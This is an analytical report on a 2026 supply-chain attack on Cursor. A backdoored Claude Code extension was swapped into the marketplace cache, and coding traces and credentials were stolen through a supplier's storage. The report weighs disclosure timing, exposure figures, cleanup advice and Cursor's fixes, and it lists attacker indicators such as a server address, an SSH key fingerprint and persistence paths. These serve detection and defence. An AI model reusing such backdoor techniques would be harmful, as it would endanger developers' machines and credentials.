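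The list may also be only partly chronological. The entry on detection also covers restoring disabled services, which could have continued long after October 29. Cursor may have put its whole internal response under one heading and described the extension separately. On November 13 it referred to an investigation "over the past two weeks", which suggests the investigation began around October 30. In the first notice, Cursor said it had identified a security incident "today", but it was referring to the extension and may have known about other activity.

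The numbered order is the more natural reading, but it does not establish even an approximate date. The date matters for judging Cursor's response. If Cursor knew before October 29, it had a chance to lock down the systems that deliver software to users, and it left a known break-in out of its first notice. If it didn't, its monitoring missed the copying of the shared data and the logins to its internal tools until the attacker did something visible.

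### What Fireworks told its customers

Neither company has published when Fireworks first contacted Cursor, and Cursor credits its own monitoring with the discovery. If Fireworks warned Cursor on October 9, when Fireworks published its first bulletin, Cursor had almost three weeks to replace credentials before the attack on the marketplace.

Fireworks told Uber on October 9 but did not warn Notion until November 2. Cursor could have heard on either date or at any time in between.

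Uber and Notion were more precise than Cursor about what they did next. Uber cut its data connections the same day. Notion disconnected its systems by the morning after its first warning and deleted its data from Fireworks the day after that, according to its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Cursor also cut Fireworks off, but its customers cannot tell whether that was before or after the malicious extension appeared.

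### Can the outages date the detection?

Since Cursor disabled features after detecting the intruder, its record of outages might seem to offer a clue. There is no shortage of candidates in October:

- On the evening of October 12, Pacific time, Cursor reported a widespread problem affecting the editor, its cloud agents (agents that run on remote servers) and other services. Prismix's *Investigating service degradation* (2026) records no cause.
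- On October 28, the day before the attack, Cursor had a major incident titled "Multiple services degraded". It appears in the outage list of Pingoru's *Multiple services degraded* (2026), a page from a service that copies companies' status reports.
- On October 29, Cursor reported trouble with VS Code extensions, followed by separate problems with cloud agents and automatic reviews.
- Late on October 30, Pacific time, Cursor began investigating another problem with cloud agents, automations and its website.

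The marketplace shutdown probably caused the extension trouble on October 29. The later problems that day and on October 30 are consistent with the precautionary shutdowns, since Cursor was certainly responding to the attack by then. The October 28 outage could be the most telling, because if it was a precautionary shutdown, Cursor knew about the intruder before the extension went up.

But Cursor often has outages. According to APIStatus.watch's *Is Cursor down?* (2026), Cursor reported 89 incidents between mid-July and mid-October and had some degradation or outage on 49 of 90 days. Any given date in October therefore had a better than even chance of degradation or an outage without any attacker. The week before October 28 looks ordinary too. The incidents listed in Pingoru's *Payment System Sync Issues* (2026) include errors in particular AI models, an outage of the Grok models, trouble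 with a code hosting service and a four-minute payment fault, and none of the incident titles mentions security.

Companies tend to describe a security shutdown on a status page as a "service degradation", at least at first, so the lack of any mention of an attack is also weak evidence. Only Cursor's internal records could connect one of these outages to the intruder.

### Who found the malicious extension?

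Both Cursor and Phorion describe finding the extension, and their accounts do not show who was first.

Cursor wrote that it removed the malicious version "immediately upon detection". If so, it detected the version shortly before 1:35 pm on October 29, about 11 hours after the first malicious download became available. Cursor did not explain how it found the file. In November it credited its monitoring systems with finding "the unauthorized activity", but that phrase comes before the entry on the extension and may refer only to the earlier thefts. Neither statement rules out that an outside report prompted the removal.

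Hall wrote on October 30 that Phorion had "detected" the backdoor and "discovered" the compromise. Cursor had already removed the release, as he noted in the same article. His wording is consistent with Phorion finding the malware on October 29 and waiting to publish, or identifying it independently after the removal. Security companies often use "discovered" for their own findings even when someone else found the same thing first.

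Cursor and Phorion could easily have found the malicious extension separately. Phorion's monitoring software should detect an editor extension that adds an SSH key and a startup program. Cursor could check its own cache for unexpected changes, which Phorion could not see. A timestamped alert or an email from one company to the other would show whether they found it independently.

### Was the first notice prompt?

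The notice is dated October 29. Cursor's November report gives that date in its opening but October 30 elsewhere. Time zones could explain the mismatch, since many publishing systems use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and October 30 began in UTC at 5 pm on October 29 in California.

Socket published its article about the removal at 2:26 am Pacific on October 30. If Socket relied on Cursor's notice, Cursor had published that notice less than 13 hours after taking the files down.

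The notice was quick and useful. It gave users the exposure window, a way to check their computers, and scripts to remove the malware. Cursor had to correct some technical details the next morning, but waiting to get them all right would have left the malware's scripts on people's computers for longer.

### Should Cursor have disclosed the wider theft sooner?

Cursor's notice described "a security incident involving a specific extension package". Neither the notice nor its October 30 revision mentioned Fireworks, the copied coding sessions or the intrusion into Cursor's internal tools. In November, however, Cursor said it had announced that it was investigating "a security incident and a malicious, unauthorized copy" of the extension, which makes the notice sound broader than it was.

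The omission could have misled people who had never installed Claude Code. Someone who had sent a password to Cursor's support team, or whose coding sessions contained an API key, had no reason to think the notice concerned them. If they had known, they might have replaced those credentials two weeks earlier.

How much harm Cursor's public silence did depends on when it contacted people privately. Cursor said it emailed team administrators a list of the exposed keys and asked the issuing services to cancel them. If it did this in the first few days, most of the people at greatest risk did not need a public statement. Cursor says its notifications began on October 30, but it does not say when it sent the emails about exposed keys or told customers about their support data.

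Cursor had a good reason to wait before publishing a full account, because early statements about a breach are often wrong, and usually too reassuring. On October 9, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' datasets, but it reversed this a month later. Notion at first understood that the attacker had taken only artificial test data. Fireworks did not confirm the final set of files until November 8, and Notion contacted the affected customers the next day. Cursor had to trace the attacker through several systems and search old coding sessions for secrets, so two weeks is not an unreasonable time for a detailed report.

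Secrecy may also have helped while the attacker was still active, which was until at least November 1, because publishing the route would have revealed which stolen credentials Cursor knew about. This argument is weakened by the fact that the attacker had already seen Cursor remove the extension and had lost a server. It also does little to justify secrecy during the twelve days after November 1.

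It was reasonable for Cursor to wait for the details, but it should have disclosed in October that the breach might be wider instead of describing the incident so narrowly. Even if it first learned of the intruder through the extension, it knew by the time of the notice that someone had accessed its marketplace cache. It could have said that it was investigating how, that other data might be involved and that more information would follow. Users could then have replaced their most sensitive credentials as a precaution.

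### Legal and regulatory consequences

The Fireworks breaches have led to formal notices to regulators and at least one police report. According to David, Uber notified state attorneys general on November 10, a month after it learned that someone had read its driver's license data. The filings include one in Iowa, and California's attorney general also lists the breach. 杨 reported that Fireworks had informed law enforcement.

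Cursor's position differs from Uber's because the data involved is different. State breach laws in the United States generally cover particular types of personal information, such as driver's license numbers, and often don't cover business contact details or source code. Some of the credentials that users sent to Cursor's support team might count, since California's law, for example, covers an online account name together with its password.

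European rules are broader, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation counts names and email addresses in support messages as personal data. A company that decides how such data is used must normally notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If it handles the data for a business customer, it must inform that customer without undue delay.

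The date of detection could therefore matter legally. If Cursor learned of a reportable breach on October 29, the 72 hours would have ended on November 1. Cursor's November account of whom it notified lists users, team administrators and the services that had issued exposed keys, but no regulators. Cursor may still have contacted some, because companies can notify European regulators confidentially.

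## How many people were affected, and how did the estimate change?

Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users may have received the malicious extension on October 29. It has not published how many people installed it or how many computers ran its code. The estimate doesn't cover people whose data the attacker took from Cursor's shared storage and internal tools. Cursor gave percentages for two groups of these people and no figures for the other groups.

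### The same number with a different meaning

| Cursor's text | Figure | Whom it describes | Malicious versions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice, October 29 | At most 5,000 | Users who "were affected" | 2.1.313 |
| Revised notice, October 30 | None | Nobody | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 |
| Report, November 13 | At most 5,000 | Users who requested certain cached versions and "potentially received" the malicious build | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 |

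In its first notice, Cursor wrote that "At most 5,000 users were affected" and promised to contact them directly, but it did not define "affected". Further down the page, it gave users a stricter test, a command that looked for the attacker's SSH key and described a computer without the key as "not impacted". A user could therefore be counted as affected even if their computer was "not impacted", for example because the download had failed.

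The revised notice omits both the number and the promise to contact people. Cursor said the revision updated the indicators of compromise and clarified the affected versions, but did not mention removing an estimate. Bot Mutiny found no number on the English page on November 1 either, so the omission is not an error in the Japanese translation. Bot Mutiny therefore credited the 5,000 figure to BleepingComputer, a security news site, although Cursor had published it itself.

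Cursor has not explained why it removed the number. It had just added a second malicious version to the notice, so it may have wanted to recount. It may also have accidentally cut the sentence when it rewrote the opening paragraph to list unaffected products. People who read the notice in the first half of November found no official estimate there.

On November 13, Cursor repeated its upper limit but claimed less about the users it covered. It said these users had "requested specific cached versions of the extension on October 29" and had potentially received the malicious build.

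Cursor's upper estimate stayed at 5,000 after it added a second version, which is a little surprising. Cursor may have counted requests for both versions from the start. The file hashes in the first notice offer some support for this, because one of the files listed as 2.1.313 was really 2.1.312, so Cursor either was already looking at both versions or had confused them. Or 5,000 may be a round number high enough to cover the extra requests.

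Outsiders can't check the estimate because Cursor has not said how many of its users had Claude Code installed, or whether it counted requests from all of October 29 or only from the hours when the malicious files were up. Eleven hours of automatic updates could have reached a large share of the people who had Claude Code installed.

### What the first list of files missed

Cursor's corrections to the hashes were larger than the short note on the revised page suggests. These are the first eight characters of each package's hash:

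| Package | First notice | Revised notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.312 for Mac | Not listed | `fcbb327e` |
| 2.1.312 for Windows | Not listed | `3de17229` |
| 2.1.313 for Mac | `432ccdee` | `80402fdc` |
| 2.1.313 for Windows | `3de17229` | `6786ec90` |

How much the corrections mattered to someone who had searched with the first list depends on what they searched for:

- **Package hashes.** A search on Windows would have found 2.1.312, under the wrong version number, and missed 2.1.313. A search on a Mac would have missed both.
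- **The version number.** A search for 2.1.313 would have missed every copy of 2.1.312.
- **The attacker's key or server address.** This search would have worked for both versions, because Cursor did not have to correct either item.

Most individual users probably lost nothing, because Cursor had told them to look for the key. The risk was greater in companies where an administrator searched download records or software inventories and then declared the computers clean.

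Outside advice also omitted version 2.1.312. Hall told organizations to look for 2.1.313, and Phorion added 2.1.312 only on October 31, after Cursor's revision. Ars Technica, The Register and BleepingComputer also named only 2.1.313 at first. The uncorrected list was on Cursor's site for less than a day, but anyone who relied on an early article may never have seen the correction.

Cursor did not say what the discarded Mac hash, `432ccdee`, belonged to. It may have been a mistake or identify another altered copy. An administrator who finds a file with that hash should still treat it as suspicious.

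The revised notice also specifies the Windows and macOS builds, but it lists package hashes only for Macs with Apple processors and Windows PCs with 64-bit Intel or AMD processors. The attacker may not have altered the builds for Intel Macs and Windows PCs with Arm processors, but Cursor has not confirmed this. The key check works on those builds too.

### From a download request to a login

A person is exposed when malware could have reached them, and compromised when it did reach them and ran. The 5,000 figure is a ceiling on exposure. Five things had to happen before the attacker could use someone's computer:

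1. **The editor requested the extension.** Cursor's servers can record this, and it is what the November figure counts.
2. **The computer received the malicious file.** Some requests may have failed or returned a clean copy. Cursor's word "potentially" allows for this, though it did not explain how a user could have requested one of these versions and not received the malware.
3. **The editor installed it.** This normally follows a download without any action by the user.
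4. **The code ran.** Loading the extension was enough, as OpenSourceMalware found, but an editor that was already open may have kept running the old version until its next restart, so a few people could have installed the malicious version and replaced it before it ever ran.
5. **The attacker logged in.** This also required a running SSH service, which most of the computers probably did not have.

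Cursor has published a number only for the first step. Lazzaroni pointed out on November 14 that Cursor had not disclosed how many infected downloads there were or how many computers ran the malware. Le Monde Informatique described the 5,000 as potential distributions, not confirmed infections.

The largest drop was probably between the fourth and fifth steps. Receiving, installing and running the extension could all happen automatically, so most people who received the malicious file probably ran it. The number of compromised users could be close to the upper limit if nearly all the requests Cursor counted returned that file, or far lower if Cursor counted broadly to be safe.

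More than 5,000 computers could have been infected even if no more than 5,000 users were affected. A developer with a laptop and a desktop might have received the malware on both but counted as one user.

Cursor could narrow the range if its cache logged which file it sent in response to each request. Counting the computers that ran the code would be harder. The check Cursor gave users only prints a result on their screens, so Cursor learns the result only if they report it. Any surviving records from the attacker's server would be a better source for this count.

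Checking which version people have installed now would not give a reliable count either. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, an independent researcher told Ars Technica that Anthropic released version 2.1.314 several hours after the malicious copies appeared. An editor that later updated to that version would show a clean version number even if the attacker's scripts were still on the computer.

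Some press accounts kept these distinctions better than others. Rojas accurately wrote on November 20 that up to 5,000 developers were exposed to "an attempted SSH backdoor". The headline on Lazzaroni's article said that hackers had got into users' computers, which Cursor has not confirmed.

### Exposed coding sessions and API credentials

Cursor's November report also gave two figures for the data copied from the storage it shared with Fireworks:

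- Fewer than 0.05% of users had coding agent traces exposed.
- Less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed.

A rate of 0.05% is 500 people per million users, and 0.01% is 100 per million customers. Both are upper limits, so the true numbers are lower.

Cursor's report did not give its total number of users or customers, so these rates do not provide firm headcounts. However, 0.05% of 10 million users is 5,000, so if Cursor based the percentage on fewer than 10 million users, the maximum for exposed traces is below the maximum of 5,000 for the extension.

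It is also unclear which users the 0.05% refers to. Cursor wrote that "For users not using Privacy Mode", traces were exposed for fewer than 0.05% of users. Lazzaroni read this as a share of the users without Privacy Mode, while Le Monde Informatique reported it as a share of all users. If Cursor had a million users, 400,000 of them without Privacy Mode, the upper limit would be 200 people on Lazzaroni's reading and 500 on Le Monde Informatique's.

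The percentage also depends on the total number of users Cursor counted, because a larger total gives a smaller percentage for the same number of people affected. Most of the traces came from 2025, and Cursor did not say whether it compared the people in them with its users at that time, its current users or every account ever opened.

The 0.01% is a share of customers, and a customer is not necessarily one person. Cursor sells to teams, so a company with hundreds of developers might count as a single customer, and one exposed API credential could affect everyone there. Because the two percentages have different bases, they don't imply that one in five people with exposed traces also had a credential exposed.

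"Exposed" also has a more definite meaning here than it does for the extension, because the attacker copied data from the storage bucket. Some of the 5,000 may have received nothing malicious from the extension. The owner of an exposed API credential should assume that the attacker has it, even without evidence that anyone has used it.

Cursor said it had notified everyone whose traces were exposed, and that anyone who received no notification was not in the exposed traces. Individual users can therefore tell whether they were affected without working out the percentages, provided that Cursor identified everyone correctly and its messages arrived. Someone who used Cursor in 2025 with a former employer's email address could easily have missed the message.

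### Why the groups do not add up to a total

The simplest problem with adding these groups to the 5,000 is that it would count some people two or three times. A developer could have had a trace exposed and also received the malicious extension. Most people whose API credentials were exposed should also be among those with exposed traces, since Cursor said the credentials were in the traces.

If Cursor had 2 million users, for example, at most 1,000 would have had traces exposed. Adding the 5,000 gives a maximum of 6,000 people across the two groups. The true total could be much lower, because both figures are upper limits and the groups may overlap. The API credential figure cannot be added to this total because it counts customers rather than individual people.

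The total for the whole incident could exceed even the 6,000, because Cursor gave no numbers for the groups whose data the attacker reached through its internal tools, such as people who had written to its support team. Any of these groups could be larger than those Cursor gave figures for. This seems most likely for people whose usage data or contact details were reached, because companies often keep such records for a large part of their customer base. Cursor said only that "the vast majority of customers were not affected" and that it had contacted everyone who was.

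The groups also faced different risks. The extension put a person's computer at risk on October 29, while the traces exposed work mostly from the year before. Privacy Mode kept people's prompts and code out of the stolen data but didn't stop the extension, so a Privacy Mode user who read that their data was safe could still have had the attacker's key on their computer.

Cursor's figures exclude people who do not use Cursor. A contractor might have pasted a client's database password into a coding session, or kept it on a computer that received the malicious extension. The client would then be at risk even if they did not use Cursor, and would probably hear about it only from the contractor.

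## What were affected developers told to do, and was it enough?

Cursor told affected developers to check for the attacker's key, clean the computer and replace their credentials. That was probably enough for most of them, provided they did all of it. The weakest part was the quick check, under which a computer counts as "not impacted" if the attacker's key is absent, even if other traces of the malware are present. Cursor also gave no advice on saving evidence before the clean-up, and no criteria for when a computer needed a full rebuild.

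### Cursor's advice, step by step

The revised notice addressed anyone who installed or updated to 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 on Windows or macOS during the exposure window. Cursor gave them five steps:

1. **Run the quick check.** A short command looks for the attacker's key, labeled `svc-telemetry`, in the user's list of accepted SSH keys. The malware could add the key without administrator rights, so the key should be on most computers where the code ran.
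2. **Search for the other indicators of compromise** in records from security software, the network and extension installations. A company can find affected computers this way without relying on every employee to run the command.
3. **Isolate computers that show signs of the malware.** Disconnecting a computer cuts the tunnel and stops an intruder from using it to reach other systems.
4. **Remove the key, the startup entries and the running tunnel, and consider a rebuild.** Cursor supplied scripts for the removal.
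5. **Replace credentials, working from a trusted computer.** An attacker who still had access to the infected computer could copy the new passwords too. Cursor included login sessions in this step, because a stolen session can keep working after a password change.

The second and third steps are written for developers who have an IT team. A freelancer has no central logs to search but can look for the files by hand.

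Cursor told people who found the key to continue with steps 3 to 5. Someone who didn't find it would see "machine not impacted" and probably not search for anything else.

### Uninstalling and the clean-up scripts

Uninstalling Claude Code deletes the extension's own folder. It leaves behind the attacker's key in the user's SSH folder, the tunnel script in the hidden `.config` folder, and the operating system entry that starts the script.

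Stopping the tunnel by hand may not work either. OpenSourceMalware found that the malware's startup entry on a Mac uses a setting called KeepAlive, which makes macOS restart the program whenever it stops. A user has to remove the startup entry as well.

Cursor's scripts remove the extension, the startup entries, the running tunnels and the key. They then check for leftovers and, if they find any, finish with a non-zero exit status, a number that most command windows don't display. Typing `echo $?` on a Mac, or `$LASTEXITCODE` in PowerShell on Windows, straight after the script runs shows the number.

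The Mac script must run under the affected user's account, not as root (the account with full control of the system), probably because the malware's files are in the user's home folder and root has a different one. On a shared Mac, each person who used Cursor should run it. The Windows script needs administrator rights, presumably because an ordinary user can't delete a scheduled task that runs with full system rights.

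Cursor's description of the scripts doesn't mention switching SSH off. If the malware managed to turn it on, the service might still be running after the clean-up, although the attacker's key would no longer work. People who don't use SSH should check that Remote Login is off on a Mac, or that no OpenSSH server is running on Windows.

The scripts also delete files that an investigator would want. CodeReport Global's *Claude Code 2.1.313 Backdoor* (2026), a short guide from a developer news site, told organizations to save the extension package, SSH files, startup settings and activity records before cleaning. The site did no malware research, but saving evidence first is standard practice, and Cursor should have included this step.

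The SSH login log is probably the most valuable record to save. The tunnel ended on the victim's computer, so a login through it would be logged as coming from that same computer, which is unusual enough to stand out. Cursor's notice doesn't mention this clue.

### Does a missing key mean a clean computer?

Usually it does, but the check only shows that one label is absent from the files it reads. There are several ways this could mislead:

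- **The extension has not loaded yet.** An editor left open since the update may still be running the old version. The check would find nothing, and the malware would add the key at the next restart.
- **Someone has already removed the key.** The user may have deleted it, or a company tool that manages SSH keys may have overwritten the list. The startup script would remain.
- **The malware could not write the key.** The key list might be read-only, for example. The malware could still have sent its report and installed its startup script.
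- **The check ran in the wrong account.** An administrator who logs in to an employee's Mac under their own name checks their own key list.
- **The file was unreadable.** Cursor's Mac command begins `grep -qs`, and the `s` hides error messages about files. The user gets the same reassuring result whether the command searched the file or failed to open it.
- **The attacker changed the label.** Anyone who logged in could have renamed the key or added a different one.

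Hall advised checking the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from the key, rather than relying only on its label. The command `ssh-keygen -lf ~/.ssh/authorized_keys` lists the fingerprints of all accepted keys. The attacker's key has the fingerprint `SHA256:0Z6R+DF64Do2nwQic8a7kkfDLNNk4IiK+2U2Rci4htk`. Searching for this fingerprint finds the key even if the key was renamed, but does not find a second key that the attacker added later.

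Most of these cases are unlikely on a single developer's laptop, but a company with a thousand laptops could easily run into a few. Cursor's revised notice kept the words "machine not impacted". CodeReport Global used almost the same command with a more accurate message, which says only that the label is not in that file.

### What else to look for

Cursor's notice lists enough other traces to make up for most of the check's weaknesses. These are the main files and startup entries:

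| Trace | Mac | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel script | `~/.config/.smt` | `.config\smt.cmd` in the user's folder | `~/.config/.smt` |
| Key for the tunnel | `~/.config/.smtk` | `.config\smtk` in the user's folder | `~/.config/.smtk` |
| Temporary copy of that key | `.stk_` plus ten characters, in the temporary folder | Same | Same, in `/tmp` |
| Startup entry | `com.apple.sysmond.plist` in the user's `Library/LaunchAgents` | Scheduled task `SysMon`, or `sysmon.cmd` in the Startup folder | An `@reboot` line in the user's scheduled tasks |

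The startup entries use the names of real software. macOS has a process called sysmond, and Microsoft offers a monitoring tool called Sysmon that many companies install. Administrators should identify the entries by the exact locations in the table, or they may delete a legitimate tool.

The main network sign of infection is any connection to `134.209.82.225`, on port 22 for the tunnel or port 8099 for the malware's report. The malware also used two public services to look up the computer's internet address. Many legitimate programs use them too, so Cursor warned that contact with them does not prove that a computer was infected.

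Cursor also listed commands that the malware runs, including the one that turns on Remote Login on a Mac. Searching logs for that command alone would miss most infected Macs, because the coding mistake that Hall found would keep it from appearing there.

Developers can also detect the attack by checking the extension's main file, `extension.js`, which contains the attacker's server address and the key's label in both malicious versions. Cursor gave a single hash for the altered code, covering both versions and both operating systems. It may be the hash of only the lines the attacker inserted, in which case no complete file would match it, so searching the file for the address and label is more reliable.

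### What should Linux users do?

Cursor listed Linux traces but named no Linux build as malicious, and it wrote instructions and scripts only for Windows and macOS. It did not say that it had examined the Linux builds and found them clean.

Linux users can check for the malware in a minute. The Mac check works unchanged on Linux, and `crontab -l` shows whether the malware added its startup line.

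This is worth doing even for some people who run Cursor on a Mac or Windows computer. Cursor can open projects on a remote Linux machine, and editors of this kind usually run some extensions there. The key could also have spread without a malicious Linux build, because some developers copy their SSH settings between machines, and some universities and companies give several computers one shared home folder. A Linux server, where SSH is normally running, might then accept a key that the malware added on a Mac.

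### Investigate, or assume the worst?

Cursor's advice for individual users depended on whether they found the key. Hall was stricter. On October 30, he told organizations to bring in incident response specialists wherever they found version 2.1.313 in use, even without evidence that the backdoor worked. Two weeks later, Windows Forum took a position closer to Cursor's, telling Windows administrators to look for the SSH backdoor's startup entries and not to assume a compromise.

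The case for Hall's standard is that, for a company with access to its customers' systems, missing one real login could be far worse than investigating twenty computers unnecessarily.

However, most of these computers probably had SSH turned off, so the attacker could not log in to them. Replacing every credential takes a developer hours and can break working software, and wiping a computer takes a day or more. A small team that did all this for everyone who had Claude Code installed would put a lot of work into computers that had never been in danger.

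Hall's trigger is sensible for companies, but it has to include version 2.1.312 and should apply only to copies from Cursor's marketplace, since a search by version number alone could flag people who got the extension elsewhere. It is reasonable for an individual to look for the key and the other traces, then do a full clean-up if any turn up.

Within a day or so, on the evening of October 30, Pacific time, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) offered separate guidance on detecting and removing the backdoor.

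### When is cleaning not enough?

Cursor left its users to decide whether to clean an affected computer or rebuild it by wiping it and reinstalling the operating system. Rebuilding matters when an attacker has logged in, because the attacker could have hidden something that Cursor's scripts don't look for.

Whether to clean or rebuild the computer should depend mainly on whether a login was possible. If SSH was off throughout and Cursor ran without administrator rights, cleaning should be enough. If SSH was on, the login log may be enough to decide. An unexplained login from the computer itself is a good reason to rebuild, and so is a log that is missing or doesn't go back to October 29.

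On Windows, creating the `SysMon` task requires administrator rights, so a computer with the task is a stronger candidate for a rebuild than one with only the fallback script in the Startup folder.

### The clean version, 2.1.314

The Hacker News reported on October 30 that Anthropic had published version 2.1.314 to both Open VSX and Microsoft's store. Editors that update automatically will replace the malicious version with this one because its version number is higher.

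The update leaves the key and startup script in place, and the editor eventually deletes the old extension folder along with the altered file. Developers should therefore check any computer that could have received the malware, whatever version of the extension it has now.

Cursor's script removes the malicious extension, so developers who want Claude Code back have to reinstall it. Cursor's notice did not list a safe version to install, but 2.1.314 or any later version is the obvious choice.

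### An example: an update at 9 am

Suppose a developer's editor automatically updated Claude Code at 9 am Pacific on October 29, and she restarted it ten minutes later. She works on a recent MacBook with Remote Login off. Jenn Gile, a co-founder of OpenSourceMalware, warned in The Hacker News that anyone with automatic updates turned on could have received the malware.

The update came about six and a half hours into the exposure window. It is unclear which of the two malicious versions she received, because Cursor has not said when it served each one. After the restart, the malware added the key and sent its report. Cursor removed the extension at 1:35 pm, but that did not affect her computer, which kept trying to open the tunnel every minute or so, even after the attacker's server went offline.

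The next day she reads Cursor's notice. The Extensions panel shows 2.1.314, but the quick check finds the key. She disconnects the MacBook and uses another computer to download the script. Then she copies the suspicious files and the login records to a USB stick, confirms that Remote Login is still off, and runs the script under her own account. It exits with status zero, and a second search finds none of the files in the table.

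She doesn't need to rebuild. From the other computer, she replaces her cloud keys, code hosting tokens and SSH keys, and logs out of her open sessions. The attacker probably never saw any of these, but replacing them protects her if she is wrong about Remote Login.

If Remote Login had been on, the attacker could have logged in to the developer's computer from shortly after 9:10 am until the server went down. The developer would then have to search the login records for that whole period, and rebuild the computer if they were incomplete. If she had left her editor open since the day before, the quick check might have found nothing wrong while the malicious extension was waiting for a restart.

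### People whose credentials were in Cursor's data

People whose credentials were in stolen coding sessions needed different help, because that theft left nothing to clean on their own computers. Cursor emailed team administrators a list of the keys to replace and asked the services that issued those keys to cancel them. It also notified customers directly if their support messages or business data might have been involved.

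The lists were useful because few people remember what they pasted into a coding session a year earlier. Asking the issuing services to cancel keys was a good backup, since they can do so even if the customer never opens Cursor's email. But software still using a cancelled key may stop working without warning, and no outside service can cancel a password for a company's own database.

The lists include only the secrets that Cursor's search found. Its redaction had already missed these credentials once, and a second search could miss others, especially plain passwords. Anyone who learned that their sessions were exposed should also replace any passwords they might have typed there, even if Cursor did not list them. They should also check the affected accounts' access logs and bills, because replacing a key does not reveal whether someone used the old one.

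## What did Cursor change, and would it stop a repeat?

Cursor closed the route this attacker took, but it has not announced a change that would make every editor reject a file swapped in the marketplace cache. It already had a check that should do this, which was an option for enterprise teams in August 2026, two months before the attack. An attacker who got write access to the cache again could therefore probably reach ordinary users, although Cursor's new network limits should make that access harder to get.

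### How Cursor vetted extensions before the attack

Cursor's *Extensions* page, as of August 2026, describes a proxy server between the editor and Open VSX. Cursor used commercial security tools there to check extensions for malware, and blocked any that failed. It also followed reports of new threats and added to its blocklist.

Open VSX had its own scan. After a security incident at the registry, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced automated scanning of extensions at publication for malicious code patterns and embedded secrets, such as an access token that a publisher left in a package by mistake. A new version of Claude Code should therefore have gone through two scans, run by different organizations, before reaching a Cursor user.

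Other weaknesses in this system were known before October 2026, and most involved extension names. VS Code recommends certain extensions when it finds a matching file or program on the computer, such as a PostgreSQL database. Cursor and other forks inherited the list of recommendations, but some of the extensions on it existed only in Microsoft's store, and their names were unclaimed on Open VSX. Anyone could have registered one of those names, uploaded malware under it and waited for Cursor to recommend it.

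Koi, a security company, registered six of these names itself and uploaded empty placeholders, according to its report *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*. More than 1,000 developers installed them, even though their descriptions labeled them as placeholders. Koi reported the flaw to Cursor on November 24, 2025, and Cursor fixed it by December 1. Google, whose Antigravity editor had the same flaw, closed Koi's report twice without a fix before accepting it, and took until January 1 to fix the flaw. The makers of Windsurf, another fork, never replied. Koi sells software that monitors extensions, so it gains from the publicity, but its dates and install counts are specific.

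Cursor's fix did not cover every way of installing the wrong extension. In 2026 a user complained in *Flawed extension scanning* that Cursor had installed malware while copying their extensions from VS Code. They had been using a harmless extension called vscode-checkpoints, but on Open VSX somebody else had claimed its publisher's name and uploaded a different program. The user found that this program was sending data to an outside website. A corrected list of recommendations would not have prevented this, because the extension's name came from the user's VS Code installation.

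The user asked how obfuscated code from a new GitHub account could have passed Cursor's scan. This is one person's report, but they attached the package, and they wrote that the extension was removed after hundreds of installs. If the Eclipse Foundation's scan was running by then, it also missed the package.

To address confusion over names, Cursor gave a badge to publishers it had verified. In *Extension publisher verified on OpenVSX not showing as such in Cursor*, JBL_Sonar, who worked for the software company SonarSource, asked why the company's badge was missing. A Cursor employee explained that Cursor did its own verification and did not accept Open VSX's. The main requirement was that the publisher's website and its Open VSX listing link to each other. The process could be quick. Xie (2026), in *Extension Verification*, applied one morning in March and had the badge that afternoon.

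By August 2025, Cursor also warned users before they installed an extension from an unverified publisher. The complaint in *Unverified extensions security issue* shows why users wanted this. Credential-stealing malware was posing as a popular extension on Open VSX, with 2 million downloads listed against 64,000 for the original. Without a badge or a warning, a careful user comparing the two would probably have picked the malware.

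None of these checks on names would have helped on October 29, because the malicious copy appeared under Anthropic's name, where people expected to find Claude Code. Team administrators could also restrict developers to a list of approved extensions, but a company whose developers used Claude Code would have had it on the list.

### Why scanning uploads could not catch the swap

The altered packages went straight into the cache, bypassing both the Eclipse Foundation's scan and Cursor's own. At most, the scanners had examined Anthropic's genuine files, which even a stricter scanner would have correctly passed.

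Cursor could rescan packages while they are in the cache, or whenever one of them changes. A second scan would have had a fair chance of flagging the attacker's 66 lines, because they edited the user's list of accepted SSH keys, which few extensions have reason to do. But a scanner has to judge whether code is harmful, and an attacker can try out new code on commercial scanners until it passes. Checking whether the cached file matches the one Open VSX published is more reliable, because the result does not depend on what the code does.

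### What Cursor changed

Cursor listed its completed measures in the November 13 report. Most of them match a step in the attack:

| Measure | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Moved all inference off Fireworks, deactivated its key and cut its access to shared data | The exposed key and the storage bucket | Other suppliers that hold Cursor's data or keys |
| Replaced the exposed credentials it found, then all credentials in use across its internal systems | Logins with the stolen secrets | Secrets that people leave lying around in future |
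| Expanded network limits on where credentials work | Use of a stolen credential from the attacker's own computer | Services without such limits, and attackers inside an allowed network |
| Added secret scanning to all code repositories and extended it to other internal data | Working credentials in archived code and similar places | Secrets that the scanner does not recognize |
| Checked that every other extension was authentic, and reviewed and rebuilt the marketplace store | Other altered packages | Later changes to the rebuilt store |
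| Redeployed all production systems and reviewed each internal service before restoring it | Any hidden access the attacker had left | A new break-in |

Cursor also hired the outside forensics experts and contacted the people affected. These steps helped with the investigation and clean-up but did not block a route that another attack could use.

Much of this list is repair work. Replacing credentials, rebuilding the store and redeploying production removed whatever the attacker had or might have left behind, but Cursor would have to repeat these steps after another break-in. The network limits and secret scanning provide ongoing protection.

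The network limits probably matter most. This attacker used stolen credentials at every stage, from the storage bucket to the cache, and a working limit at any one stage could have ended the attack. However, Cursor added the limits only "where possible" and did not say whether the marketplace cache has one. A limit would help most there, since only a few of Cursor's own systems should need to write to the cache.

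Cutting Fireworks off from the shared data sets did more to close the attacker's route than moving inference away from Fireworks, because the attacker came in through stored training data. Cursor said that the attacker had not reached any active inference requests, and described moving inference as a precaution. Cursor could have cut off access to the data sets while still using Fireworks to answer requests.

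In his lessons from the Fireworks breaches, David recommends that companies limit each supplier's key to certain tasks and networks, send as little data as possible, know where their secrets are, and practice cutting a supplier off quickly. Cursor's list includes limiting keys to certain networks and searching for secrets, and the company has cut off one supplier. The list does not mention sending less data to the remaining suppliers or deleting old coding sessions.

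The list also doesn't include a second approval for cache changes, a safeguard that was apparently missing on October 29. Cursor may have fixed this when it rebuilt the marketplace store, but it didn't describe the new design, so outsiders can't tell whether one stolen credential would be enough again.

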